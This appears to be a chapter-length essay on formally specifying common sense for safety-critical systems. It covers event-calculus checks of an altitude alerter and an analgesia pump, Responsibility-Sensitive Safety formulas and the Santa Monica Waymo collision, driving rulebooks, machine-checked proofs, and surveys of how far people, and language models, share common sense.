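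Verifiers use this reasoning by treating a violation as the observation. They look for permitted assumptions that would produce the violation, and any set they find is a counterexample.

### An altitude alerter that resets in flight

An altitude alerter warns the pilot when the aircraft strays from the altitude the pilot selected. In *Knowledge-Assisted Reasoning of Model-Augmented System Requirements* (2021), Hall, Varanasi and colleagues, mainly from the University of Texas at Dallas and Honeywell, which makes such equipment, encode the requirements for an alerter in the event calculus. They write the requirements in English sentence templates whose keywords correspond to parts of the logic. "When" introduces an event, and "while" introduces a fluent (a condition that can change over time) that has to hold. They note that their requirements are considerably simpler than Honeywell's internal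 set.

The altitude alerter must raise an alert within one second when the altitude error, the difference between the measured and selected altitudes, rises above 200 feet. It must end all alerts when the error falls below 180 feet or rises above 1,020 feet. While the pilot is turning the selection knob, and for five seconds afterwards, it counts the error as zero, presumably to avoid false alerts while the target is changing. The fifth requirement, which looks almost pointless, is that the alerter must act after start-up as if the pilot were turning the knob.

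Avionics engineers know the reason for the fifth requirement, though the requirements don't state it. Single-event upsets, which are faults that radiation causes in electronics, can make flight software reset at random. Hall and colleagues wrote this knowledge as two general rules: a reset ends every software fluent, and it restores the fluent's start-up value. Fluents outside the software, such as the aircraft's altitude, stay as they are. They then specified that a reset may happen at any time and used s(CASP) to check whether the aircraft could be in the alerting range with the alert off.

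In their example, the pilot has selected 32,300 feet and the aircraft is at 32,200, climbing at 10 feet per second. After 30 seconds it is 200 feet above the target, and the software resets. Suppose the fifth requirement were reversed, so that the system assumed after start-up that nobody was touching the knob. The error would already be at the threshold when the software began to measure it, so the software would never register it *becoming* greater than 200 feet, and no alert would sound as the aircraft kept climbing. Under the correct requirement, the software counts the error as zero for five seconds. The measured error then jumps to its true value, by now 250 feet, which crosses the threshold and sets off the alert.

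Hall and colleagues deliberately used the wrong version of their fifth requirement. They report that with the correct version, s(CASP) finds no missed alert. They argue that a designer would probably omit the requirement or write the wrong version, because pilots rarely adjust the knob during take-off. This is plausible, but the error the method caught in the study was a planted one. They also report having given useful feedback to engineering teams on live projects, but without enough detail for a reader to judge it. At one point they swap the two versions, stating that the requirements fail the reset check with the correct one, which contradicts the worked example.

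Without the background knowledge in the reset rules, both versions of the fifth requirement would pass in this flight, because the software would be running normally when the error crossed 200 feet. The counterexample also suggests a more robust design, in which the alert is on whenever the error is in the warning range, instead of depending on the moment of crossing.

s(CASP) answered the query for a normal flight in 0.9 seconds, the reset query in 2.1 seconds, and the reset query with the wrong requirement in 0.08 seconds. Clingo took more than 40 minutes on each and generally ran out of memory because of all the separate altitudes and times.

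### A pump that could exceed its own limit

A patient-controlled analgesia (PCA) pump infuses painkiller and lets the patient request an extra dose (a bolus) by pressing a button. The Open PCA Pump Project has published a full set of development documents for such a pump, which the US Food and Drug Administration wanted as an example for industry and researchers. In *Early Validation of High-level System Requirements with Event Calculus and Answer Set Programming*, Vašíček, Arias and colleagues (2024) translated the core of the pump's requirements into the event calculus by hand. The total drug delivered is a fluent that follows a trajectory, with a different rate for each mode of delivery. A slow basal flow normally runs continuously, boluses add to it, and certain alarms cut the flow to a trickle, just enough to keep the needle from clotting.

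The team first replayed the scenarios from which the project had derived its requirements. Twelve of the 36 variants failed, all in scenarios about alarms and faults. In one, the pump should raise an alarm when the flow has been too high for 10 seconds, but the matching requirement allows it a minute.

They then checked the property that matters most to the patient, that the pump never delivers more than a maximum safe dose in any period of a prescribed length. Under the requirements, the pump must refuse a bolus that would exceed this limit. The team set the limit to leave room for two and a half boluses in four hours, started the pump at minute 60, and requested boluses at minutes 300, 340 and 380. The pump correctly refused the third. But when they moved the requests to minutes 100, 140 and 180, it delivered all three, and the patient was over the limit from minute 295 to 340.5.

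The published results fit a basal flow of 0.1 millilitres a minute, boluses of 1 millilitre and a limit of 26.5 millilitres in four hours. At minute 181, when the third bolus ends, the pump has delivered only about 15 millilitres, because the preceding four hours include a long stretch before it was switched on. The check counts only past delivery, so it allows the bolus. The basal flow then continues, with no requirement to limit it. The four-hour total reaches the limit at minute 295 and 27 millilitres at minute 300, and stays at 27 until the first bolus is more than four hours old. The specification's developers confirmed that they had left out a limit on the basal flow by mistake.

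Vašíček and colleagues concede that, as in ordinary testing, they needed luck to pick a scenario in which the overdose appears. They therefore used abduction on a routine scenario with a single bolus at minute 120, leaving the safe dose limit and the length of the period open and using s(CASP) to find values that would lead to an overdose. It returned four alternatives. In one, the period is 91 minutes, the limit is between 9.1 and 10.1 millilitres, and the overdose occurs between minutes 141 and 151.

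The basal flow alone delivers 9.1 millilitres in 91 minutes, so this limit leaves room for less than one bolus. The answer is less realistic than the scenario with three early requests, because a doctor would hardly prescribe a bolus that takes the total above the safe dose. But it exposes the same missing requirement without anyone having to think of three early requests.

To repair the model, the team made the pump assume a full period of basal flow whenever it decides on a bolus. This works as long as the basal flow alone stays below the limit. The abductive query then found no overdose. Vašíček and colleagues state that this does not prove safety, since another scenario or another choice of open values might still produce an overdose. Their search also stops at a fixed depth. s(CASP) can assume different values for the same quantity at different points in a proof, so a script narrows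 the ranges and reruns the query until the values agree or the script gives up.

In this verification problem, the requirements take the place of the system S, the ban on overdoses is Φ, and the environment E is a single written scenario with at most a few numbers left open. A positive result covers only that scenario, not other sequences of button presses. It also doesn't cover the pump's software or motor, which the model leaves out. Neither the pump nor the alerter contains a learned component. Checking requirements early is still worthwhile. *Early Validation of High-level Requirements on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Vašíček, 2025) cites an aerospace industry study which found that about 70 per cent of errors in large systems enter with the requirements, and that fixing one during integration testing costs about 16 times as much as fixing it early.

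### Running times and endless searches

Replaying a pump scenario took between 1.5 and 54 seconds. The overdose queries on the original model took 14 to 21 minutes, and the abductive ones took 38 minutes before the repair and 48 after. Running times grew exponentially with the number of bolus requests. Including the alarms for a low or empty reservoir slowed one scenario from under seven minutes to more than six hours, even though neither alarm went off. The team then split the work into two queries, first checking whether an alarm occurs and then adding the answer to the second query as a fact. This cut another scenario from 35 minutes to 12 seconds. Vašíček's 2025 summary of the project has no new results for the pump and lists searches that never end as the main obstacle.

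*On Zeno-like Behaviors in the Event Calculus with Goal-directed Answer Set Programming* (Vašíček, Arias and colleagues, 2026) explains the endless searches using the example of a bank that charges a fee once if an account falls below 1,000. A withdrawal at time 20 takes the balance below 1,000. In the event calculus, an effect holds at every moment after its event, and in continuous time there is no first moment after 20. To establish when the bank charges the fee, the solver has to rule out a slightly earlier charge, then one slightly earlier than that, and so on forever. Adding a small fixed delay to the model solves the problem. The paper also introduces an option that recognises the pattern and stops the search with a warning.

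The delay is more realistic for a system with a clock. But the requirement doesn't mention a delay, and choosing one is the kind of design decision that using the event calculus was supposed to keep out of the check.

The other 2026 paper, on hybrid solvers, keeps continuous time without s(CASP)'s backward search. Its method represents only the moments when something happens and uses a linear equation solver to find the exact times and quantities. The range of values then no longer affects the running time, although the number of events still does. In a test where someone repeatedly drops an object, s(CASP) hit the five-minute limit at eight events, while the new method handled more than 30. Vašíček and colleagues list rerunning the pump example with this method as future work.

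### Robot programs written in logic

Related logics also serve as programming languages for robots. In Golog, which builds on the situation calculus of McCarthy and Hayes, a programmer describes the effects of actions and writes a program that leaves some choices open. The robot makes those choices by reasoning about the effects. A verifier would like to prove that the program is safe whatever the robot chooses. No algorithm can do this for all Golog programs because the language is too expressive, so researchers concentrate on restricted versions.

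*Cognitive Robotics*, by Heintz, Lakemeyer and McIlraith, documents a September 2022 seminar whose working group on verification concluded that existing methods apply only to relatively simple cases. Over the following five years, the group hoped for programs that check individual plans, and for verified skills under "potentially strong" assumptions about sensors. Verified robots that reason for themselves appear only in its ten-year plan, which limits them to simple ones.

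Michael Fisher of the University of Manchester described a more modest approach at the seminar. Engineers split the robot's software into modules, prove properties of the decision-making part, test the rest, and run monitors while the robot operates. The proof depends on the output of the tested modules, as it did for the stop sign and the school bus.

### Does hand-written knowledge scale?

The usual objection to hand-written knowledge is that it is brittle and never complete. The standard example is Cyc, a hand-built knowledge base. *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* describes Cyc's results as "rather unimpressive" given the huge resources that went into it.

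The two requirements studies largely avoid the problem of writing down large amounts of everyday knowledge because they need so little of it. The alerter needed two rules about resets, which would also work for other flight software. The pump needed hardly any everyday knowledge, since the overdose follows from the requirements and some arithmetic. The studies are therefore good evidence that the event calculus suits narrow devices, but weak evidence that it can represent common sense on a larger scale. For example, the pump model doesn't distinguish who requests a dose, so it misses the danger of a visitor pressing the button for a sleeping patient. Normally, a patient who is too drowsy to press the button is protected from a further dose. Abduction can't find this hazard because it only combines assumptions that somebody has already written down.

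It is also fair to call this approach brittle. Hall and colleagues present an encoding of the requirement that a cargo door open only while the aircraft is on the ground. One rule gives the aircraft's state as "is_on_ground" and the next as "on_ground". A person overlooks the difference, but a solver treats the two names as unrelated facts. If the aircraft's state is recorded under the second name, a request to open the door ends its closed state without making it open. Unlike a wrong weight in a neural network, the mistake is at least visible in the rules, and a printed proof would lead an engineer to it.

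The amount of manual work may be the more serious limit. The pump team translated every requirement by hand, and any result holds only if the translation is right. Hall and colleagues report that their sentence templates can feasibly be translated automatically, but most specifications are in free prose. Vašíček considers using language models but hesitates because they make things up and can't explain their output, which is a problem for devices that need certification. Other researchers want learned models to supply the missing assumptions for abduction, or give household robots a written vocabulary of hazards. Checking each generated rule against its source sentence can still miss problems that arise when rules are combined, as in the Yale shooting problem, where every rule would have passed that check.

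## Rules for careful driving written as formulas

Traffic law combines exact rules, such as speed limits, with a general duty to be careful. This is the duty of care in tort law, the law that settles who pays for harm. It requires anyone whose actions could hurt others to take "reasonable care". Courts decide what was reasonable case by case, after an accident. An automated car has to decide beforehand, and formal verification requires that decision to be written as a formula.

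Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is the best-known attempt to write careful driving as a formula. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* while at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology. RSS aims for a car that never causes a crash and that makes up for reasonable mistakes by others. It does not promise absolute safety, because a car surrounded by others on a busy motorway can't avoid a crash if one swerves into it, and the car could obey a rule against ever being in that position only by staying parked.

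They also quantify the objection to relying on mileage. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. To show that a car is a thousand times safer, a company would need to drive it for about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles. Waymo's fleet was driving two million miles a week in autumn 2025, and at that rate the test would take nearly 290 years.

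RSS formalises five rules that its inventors regard as common sense:

1. Don't run into the car ahead.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't take the right of way if others aren't giving it.
4. Be careful where you can't see far.
5. Avoid any crash that you can avoid without causing another.

For example, under the third rule a green light doesn't entitle a car to drive into someone who is stuck in the junction.

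### The safe following distance

The first rule becomes a minimum gap. Suppose one car follows another in a single lane, and the leader brakes as hard as it can. The follower brakes after a response time of ρ seconds. It may have been speeding up when the leader braked, so RSS assumes it accelerates at rate a throughout that time.

If the follower's speed is v_r, it covers v_rρ + aρ²/2 metres during the response time and reaches the speed v_r + aρ. Braking at rate b, it then needs (v_r + aρ)²/2b metres to stop. The leader, travelling at v_f and braking at rate B, stops after v_f²/2B metres. The gap has to make up the difference:

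$$d = v_r\rho + \frac{a\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B}.$$

If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, about 45 mph. The follower accelerates at 3 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the leader brakes at 8 m/s². The follower covers 10.4 metres before it brakes and 57.8 metres while braking. The leader stops after 25 metres, so the gap has to be about 43 metres. If the follower is guaranteed to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, a gap of about 24 metres is enough.

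The smaller gap is safe only if the follower brakes that hard. If it keeps 24 metres and then manages only 4 m/s², perhaps because the road is wet, the gap can be 19 metres too short. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, quotes a third set of values from a study that calibrated RSS on records of real driving: a response time of 0.3 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s², and the original braking rates. These values give a gap of 34 metres. The theorem holds for all three sets, so it doesn't show which one to use.

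### Why checking the present gap is enough

The formula compares only where the two cars stop, but this is enough to rule out an earlier collision because RSS assumes that the follower brakes more gently than the leader can. In the worst case, once the follower is the faster car, it stays faster until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when the follower stops.

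In RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is below d, and the follower must then make a "proper response". It may do anything during its response time except accelerate faster than a, and then it must brake at rate b or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops first, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe.

We can prove by induction that such a car never hits the one ahead. The gap is safe when the car first sets off, because otherwise it would not be allowed to move. From any later moment when the gap is safe, a crash could happen only after the gap had shrunk to d, when the car still has exactly the distance it needs to respond. Its response therefore prevents a crash until the gap is safe again or the car is standing still, and the same argument applies from the next safe moment. Checking the present gap is enough to prevent a later crash, as with the check before accelerating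 towards the stop sign, so the car never has to predict the traffic.

When several cars are nearby, the software works out a limit for each one and applies the strictest. This works because the basic rules never require a car to accelerate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a rule that a car should speed up a little when someone approaches fast from behind. They leave it out of the basic response because it could conflict with the duty to brake for the car in front, and the proof could then no longer treat each pair of cars separately. The fifth rule allows evasive manoeuvres, but only within the limits that the basic response sets.

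The guarantee also holds only if the leader does not reverse or brake harder than B. If the leader hits a lorry and stops within a metre, the follower may crash even though it obeyed every rule. An infinite B would cover this case, but the follower would then have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary and keep 68 metres away in the example. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set such values, because each value determines what drivers may assume about one another.

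If everyone on the road follows the rules, the theorem rules out all collisions. Real traffic includes people who don't, so RSS also assigns blame for a crash to whoever broke the proper response. This can give results that few people would call common sense. The leader's proper response includes not braking harder than B while the gap behind it is unsafe, so a driver who brakes at 9 m/s² to save a child, and is hit from behind as a result, would be responsible for that collision.

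### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with no safety operator struck a girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. She had minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the company voluntarily contacted NHTSA the same day.

According to NHTSA, the child ran across the street towards the school from behind a double-parked SUV, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The NTSB, which had video from a school surveillance camera and from the Waymo car, gives a slightly different account in its preliminary findings. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that the girl got out of the last of five cars queuing at an intersection and crossed quickly between it and the car ahead. The car she got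 out of may be the SUV that NHTSA and Waymo describe. But a queue of cars outside a school at drop-off time is a stronger warning than a single parked car, because any of the doors may open.

The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) quotes Waymo's statement that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child. Waymo added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The Robot Report found this difficult to verify because Waymo had not released a video.

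A rough calculation gives the distance at which the girl came into view. A speed of 17 mph is 7.6 m/s. If the car takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, it travels 3.8 metres before braking and 3.6 metres while braking, so it needs 7.4 metres to stop. It slows to 6 mph after 3.2 metres of braking. On these assumptions, the girl came into view about 7 metres ahead, and the car needed less than half a metre more to stop in time. It would have stopped in time if it had been travelling at about 16 mph.

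If two drivers brake equally hard, the one who hits the girl at 14 mph instead of 6 started braking only about a quarter of a second later. Waymo's claim is therefore plausible, but it compares drivers who all arrive at 17 mph. A human driver who had noticed the queue and the crossing guard and slowed to 12 mph would have stopped within 5.9 metres, about a metre before the girl, even with the extra quarter-second delay.

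NHTSA opened its investigation to find out whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time. Waymo's comparison starts when the child appears, after the car had set its speed, so it doesn't show whether the car was cautious enough.

### What speed should a hidden child imply?

The fourth rule of RSS should cover a child hidden behind a parked car, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues list among their examples. Under the strictest version of the rule, a car would have to assume that every hidden spot contains something moving towards the road at any possible speed, and it could never pull out past the corner of a building. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore let the car rule out "unreasonable" situations, such as a hidden vehicle moving faster than a limit set for that place. They also let it assume that a hidden pedestrian, such as the child, won't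 jump into its path.

On this reading, the car in Santa Monica did not have to slow down before it detected the girl, although most people would expect the fourth rule to cover such a case. The definitions do allow a stricter answer, because the limits can depend on the place and the conditions. A regulator could require cars to allow for running children on streets around schools at certain hours. RSS also gives pedestrians priority on a typical residential street.

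Such a requirement translates directly into a speed. If a child may appear D metres ahead, a car with response time ρ and braking rate b can stop in time only if its speed is at most

$$v = -b\rho + \sqrt{b^2\rho^2 + 2bD}.$$

With the same half-second reaction time and braking at 8 m/s², a car can stop within 5 metres from 13 mph and within 3 metres from 9 mph. To stop within one metre, it must be travelling below 4 mph, a brisk walking pace. A child can step out one metre ahead almost anywhere cars are parked, so a rule that excluded every such collision would limit city traffic to walking pace.

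Someone therefore has to choose D, by default the developer, and accept that a car will hit a child who appears closer than D. Legislators already make a similar choice for human drivers when they set lower speed limits near schools, and NHTSA plans to examine whether the car kept to the posted limit. But the duty of care can require driving below the limit when children are nearby. A regulator would be better placed than a developer to choose D, because the people who bear the risk could take part in the decision and a single value would apply to every company's cars.

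### Ranking rules so that a lesser one can give way

A yes-or-no specification treats a collision at 6 mph and one at 17 mph as equal failures. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe an alternative they developed at the self-driving car company nuTonomy. A rule is a function r that assigns a number to every possible course of events. Zero means full compliance, and a larger number means a worse violation. For a speed limit, the number could be the time the car spends above it. For a collision with a person, they suggest the kinetic energy transferred to the body. A car moving at 6 mph has about one eighth of the energy it has at 17 mph, so the braking in Santa Monica would make the violation much smaller.

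A rulebook is a set of such rules in order of priority, and some pairs may remain unranked. Write r′ > r if r′ has the higher priority. A course of events x is at least as good as y if

$$r(x) > r(y) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{there is an } r' > r \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

for every rule r. In other words, x may violate a rule more than y does only if y does worse on some more important rule.

In one example, a car encounters an obstacle too late to stop. It can either stay in its lane and hit the obstacle or swerve across a double solid line. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule about the line, so swerving is better if the other lane is empty. If the specification required both rules without ranking them, neither option would be acceptable, and a planner would have no basis for choosing one.

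Another rulebook example resembles the conflict in Singapore's driving handbooks. An obstacle partly blocks the lane, and the car can wait behind it, squeeze past within the lane, or cross the line and leave plenty of room. The top rule is not to stay blocked, so the car can't wait. Neither the rule about keeping to the lane nor the rule about leaving enough room is ranked above the other, so the rulebook permits either way of passing. The car would squeeze past if the lane rule were ranked higher, and cross the line if the clearance rule were. An engineer can see from the rulebook that this ranking is missing, and somebody can then decide it.

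Censi and colleagues imagine an international rulebook that each country refines. They prove that certain changes, such as ranking two previously unranked rules or adding a new rule below all the others, preserve every existing strict preference. These changes suit local customs better than lessons from accidents. For example, a new rule about slowing down near schools would belong close to the top, where it can reverse earlier preferences, so engineers would have to recheck the whole rulebook.

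Strict ranking also has the drawback that the smallest violation of a higher rule outweighs any violation of a lower one. In one example, Censi and colleagues rank collisions that are the car's own fault as worse than collisions that others cause. The car then hits an obstacle in its own lane instead of swerving into an oncoming vehicle, and they write that this fully captures the idea of RSS. But the same ranking would make the car accept a severe crash that was somebody else's fault to avoid a slight scrape that was its own. They describe their examples as simplified, and a designer could prevent this by measuring the violations differently, but would again have to choose numbers, such as how severe a crash has to be before fault stops mattering. Censi and colleagues would prefer national regulations to settle the priorities after public debate.

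### Proofs that a computer can check

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote their proofs by hand, and Hasuo warns that human errors are easy to imagine in such proofs, especially for complex traffic. One worked example in the 2017 paper also seems to contain an error. For a pedestrian who stands on a residential road, reacts within half a second, and speeds up and slows down at 2 m/s², the paper correctly gives a safe distance of 50 centimetres. For a pedestrian running at 10 km/h, with the other values unchanged, the paper gives roughly 15 metres, but the formula yields about 5.

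*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) rebuilds the following-distance rule as a model in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. It proves that the rule prevents collisions and is optimal, though only for movement along the lane. It then converts the model to Python code in steps that preserve the proof. Monitors derived from the model compare it with a simulation, and a mismatch can help engineers find an error in the model.

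Some manoeuvres also have to reach a goal. Suppose that a car has to leave the motorway and stop at a given point on the hard shoulder. If it only keeps its distances, it may brake for one vehicle after another and never get there. Hasuo and colleagues developed Goal-Aware RSS for such cases. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) summarises its logic, in which a basic statement has the form

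$$[P]\;\alpha\;[Q] : S.$$

If P holds when the car starts the manoeuvre α, then α finishes, Q holds at the end, and S holds throughout. For pulling over, Q means that the car is stopped at the target, and S means that it keeps its safe distances.

The method works backwards from the goal. To stop at the target, the car must already be on the shoulder, far enough from the target and moving slowly enough. This requirement becomes the goal of the preceding lane change, which has its own requirements, and so on back to the lane where the car started. Combining these requirements gives one condition that the car can check at the outset. If it holds, the car can reach the shoulder safely. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) applies the same logic to intersections, and *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B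 Refinement* (2024) models the pull-over case in another formal language.

Each proof of this kind covers a single scenario, and Hasuo admits that proving a complete set might seem endless. He argues that the work is worthwhile because a rule, once proved, stays proved for decades. The theorem does remain valid, but the values used in it can go out of date, for instance if new cars brake harder than the assumed rate B.

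He also proposes using an incomplete set of rules in a Simplex arrangement, in which the backup carries out the proper response when an RSS condition is about to fail. The proof doesn't have to cover the main planner, which may contain learned parts. When no rule has been written for a situation, the planner operates without a guarantee. This is a practical way to use existing rules, but it helps least with unusual events because they are the least likely to have a rule.

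### Objections, a standard and the regulators

*Vision Zero* presents RSS as a formal version of "reasonable human common sense", which critics have questioned. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that RSS gives equations of motion but doesn't state its rules in a logic, so nobody can derive their consequences. It proposes using deontic logic, which expresses obligations and permissions, to say that cars must avoid aggressive driving and may drive assertively. It stresses that the line between aggressive and assertive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

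Goal-Aware RSS answers part of the objection, since its logic lets engineers derive and combine rules formally. But it deals with what a manoeuvre achieves and doesn't express obligations. The deontic version deliberately leaves out the motion of the cars, so it can't determine whether a gap of 24 metres is enough. A complete RSS rule must be safe and comply with the five principles, but Hasuo concedes that he can prove only safety rigorously, because the principles remain informal.

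Another concern is that RSS makes cars too cautious. *Vision Zero* (2019), a follow-up that extends the model to driver assistance, replies that RSS should allow agile driving, since overly defensive cars would block traffic. Hasuo still lists less conservative rules as an open task. He suggests varying the rules by region and driving culture, taking turn signals into account, and letting cars swerve as well as brake, which would permit smaller gaps between them.

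IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, lists the kinds of reasonable assumptions about other road users that a safety model must include, such as how hard the car ahead may brake. Hasuo singles it out among efforts to promote RSS. The standard doesn't set the values, so two companies can both follow it while one keeps a gap of 24 metres and the other 43.

In 2026, US regulators were still assessing caution case by case. NHTSA's phrase "appropriate caution" doesn't specify a distance or speed that an engineer could use to calculate whether 17 mph was too fast on that street. If the agency concludes that it was, developers will know only that 17 mph was too fast in those circumstances, much as drivers learn from court decisions what reasonable care requires.

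## Whose common sense to specify in health and city assistants

Regulators and courts can eventually settle how carefully a car should drive past a school. Software that advises people at home or at work also needs common sense, but it is often unclear who may decide what that should be. In his August 2026 article in IEEE Computer, Stankovic approaches this problem through three imagined assistants: one for paramedics, one for an older person living alone, and one for the people who run a city.

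### Three assistants

The paramedics' assistant suggests treatments while they work on a patient. One of Stankovic's constraints is to always check the airway of an unconscious patient, which is obvious but easy to forget under stress. With a deadline of, say, 30 seconds, it could read

$$G(\mathit{unconscious} \Rightarrow F_{[0,30]}\,\mathit{airway}),$$

where *airway* means that the assistant has told the paramedic to check. It is much harder to write down which suggestions are silly. In Stankovic's example, the assistant proposes giving oxygen, starting an intravenous line and having the patient stand up. Standing up may be nonsense for this patient, yet it is a sensible next step for someone who fainted an hour ago and feels well.

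In the older person's home, sensors in the rooms and on the body track daily activities and vital signs. A maximum drug dose is easy to state in logic. Stankovic also wants constraints to cover talk of suicide. A formula can require the assistant to alert a doctor whenever *suicidal* is true, but a person or a system has to judge when it is. For example, "You won't have to bother with me much longer" may be a warning of suicide, or it may mean that the speaker is moving in with her daughter.

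The city assistant forecasts congestion and air pollution some hours ahead and proposes measures against them. It must not send a police car the wrong way down a one-way street. This rule is simple to state, but a dispatcher might break it if the street were closed and empty. Choosing between a plan that reduces delays and one that reduces pollution requires judgement, and a traffic engineer and an environmental engineer may well choose differently.

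Stankovic concedes that adding every constraint anyone can think of does not scale. He still thinks writing constraints down is useful, because designers then know which emergencies the system covers and can add rarer ones over time.

### A proposed architecture

His design starts with a model of the application. For the paramedics, developers would tune a large language model for question answering, then for medicine, and then for the specialised language of first response. They would also make it robust, for example by cleaning the training data, training on deliberately misleading inputs and estimating how uncertain each answer is. They would then use formal methods to impose properties such as the airway rule on the model.

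Next, abduction would produce several plausible suggestions, so that the paramedic can choose among them and reject any that make no sense. Defeasible reasoning, which uses default rules, would withdraw suggestions when the situation changes, for example when a patient being treated for dizziness goes into cardiac arrest. New data would keep updating the rules, including what counts as common sense for a particular user.

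Stankovic reports no implementation or test of this proposal, and he does not expect it to give complete guarantees. The assistant would also need a further step from a suspected cause to a treatment, because abduction finds explanations, and oxygen doesn't explain a patient's symptoms. A property imposed on the language model may not hold for the final advice, because later stages could combine two acceptable suggestions into a dangerous one. The safest place to enforce the dose limit is therefore in a check on the final advice.

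It is reasonable to ask a person to filter out the nonsense if they can see the patient. But the paramedic is busy, and human checks can also fail, as when a remote agent told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals.

### Is general common sense intractable?

Stankovic doubts that anyone can solve common sense in general. He postulates that it is intractable, which in complexity theory means that the time needed to solve a problem grows too fast with its size, typically exponentially. His reason is that the right answer depends on domain, culture, personal beliefs, age, time, place, emotions and other factors, with correlations among them. He lists twelve factors and adds "etc." If each had only three possible values, twelve factors would give 531,441 combinations, and twenty would give about 3.5 billion.

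The postulate is a conjecture. To prove it, someone would first have to define the problem exactly, including what counts as a right answer, and Stankovic does not attempt this. A large number of cases doesn't by itself make a problem hard. There are roughly 10²⁰⁰ pairs of hundred-digit numbers, and a computer can multiply any pair almost instantly. Similarly, the stop sign proof covers infinitely many speeds and distances with one inequality.

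Common sense would be hard if the factors interacted so that no short rule covered many combinations at once. Correlation alone tends to make it easier, because knowing one factor helps to predict another. Most context is also irrelevant most of the time. For example, the culture and social status of the person who drops a cup don't affect how it falls. The difficult part is noticing the rare case in which something usually irrelevant matters, such as the cup being in orbit. People often notice at once, so either typical cases are tractable or people use shortcuts that sometimes fail. Stankovic would accept shortcuts, since he recommends heuristics, approximations and narrower problems.

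Stankovic also asks whether there is any class of common-sense problems for which a program could guarantee sensible answers in reasonable time. Checking drugs against a patient's conditions looks like a candidate, since ten drugs and ten conditions need only a hundred look-ups in a table of forbidden combinations. But the look-ups guarantee only that the advice agrees with the table. Many people would add "never give sugar to a diabetic" to it, although a diabetic whose blood sugar has fallen dangerously low needs sugar quickly. Stankovic suggests that people might agree more about tractable problems, but there is no obvious reason to expect this, because people can still dispute a rule that is easy to check.

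### How much people agree

His doubts about agreement come from Whiting and Watts (2024), who set out to measure how far people share common sense in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026) reuse their survey and describe it in detail in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*. It covered 4,407 statements in English and 2,046 people recruited through the online job marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant saw 50 randomly chosen statements and said whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would.

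The statements came from seven sources. *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, a set of reading group slides by Liu (2024), lists among them news articles, political campaign emails, popular sayings and two knowledge collections built for AI. Somebody had treated each statement as self-evident, or at least as plausible enough to persuade others.

Whiting and Watts score each statement on consensus and awareness. If a share p of the raters agree with it, and a share a correctly predict the majority view, then

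$$c = 2\left|p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right|, \qquad m = \sqrt{a\,c}.$$

Consensus c is zero when people split evenly and one when they are unanimous, for or against. The combined score m, called commonsensicality, is high only if people agree and know that they agree. For example, 19 of 22 raters agreed that experience is imperative to run a country, and 21 thought that most others would agree. This gives a consensus of 73 per cent, an awareness of 95 per cent and a score of 83 per cent. Only 12 of 21 raters agreed with the saying "Eighty percent of success is showing up", a consensus of 14 per cent. A person's score combines how often they side with the majority and how often they correctly predict the majority's view.

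Factual statements scored 9.4 points higher on average than opinions. Statements about the physical world scored higher than those about social life, and literal statements higher than figures of speech. In Liu's slides, technology, natural science and geography were at the high end, and philosophy, social science and religion at the low end. People systematically overestimate how many others share their religious beliefs but are almost perfectly calibrated on technical topics, according to CSSLab's *How “Common” is Common Sense?*, a project page from Watts's research group.

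Stankovic reports agreement of about 80 per cent on technology facts and about 50 per cent where behaviour and social norms matter. He presents the study as a test of AI outputs, although the participants were rating statements. If his figures are values of m, then 50 per cent with an awareness of 80 per cent, for instance, means that about two thirds of participants were on the same side, rather than that they were evenly split.

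For collective common sense, Whiting and Watts asked what share p of people hold the same beliefs about a share q of statements. Two people count as sharing a belief only if they give the same answers to both questions. According to CSSLab's *Commonsensicality*, nobody could rate all 4,407 statements, so the researchers trained a model to predict the missing answers. The 102,300 real ratings fill about 1 per cent of the complete table. In a sample of 50 statements, about 8 per cent of people shared beliefs about a quarter of the statements, and almost nobody shared beliefs about half. Liu adds in the slides that the true overlap is probably smaller, because the predictions tended to overstate agreement. Whiting told Knowledge at Wharton that each person's idea of common sense may be "uniquely their own".

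That conclusion is a little strong for the data. An average of 23 people rated each statement, so some of the apparent disagreement is noise. When Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly split the participants into random halves, the statement scores from the two halves correlated at only 0.60. The overall pattern, that people agree more about plain physical facts than about opinions on social life, is more reliable than the score of any single statement.

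A designer might ask a language model what most people think instead of running a survey. Nguyen and colleagues tested 35 models this way, and 25 scored below the median human participant. When a model was used in place of a whole population, the best model's statement scores correlated with people's at 0.43. Many models also gave probabilities close to 0 or 1, which makes a disputed statement look settled. Most of these models are now old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, so newer ones may do better.
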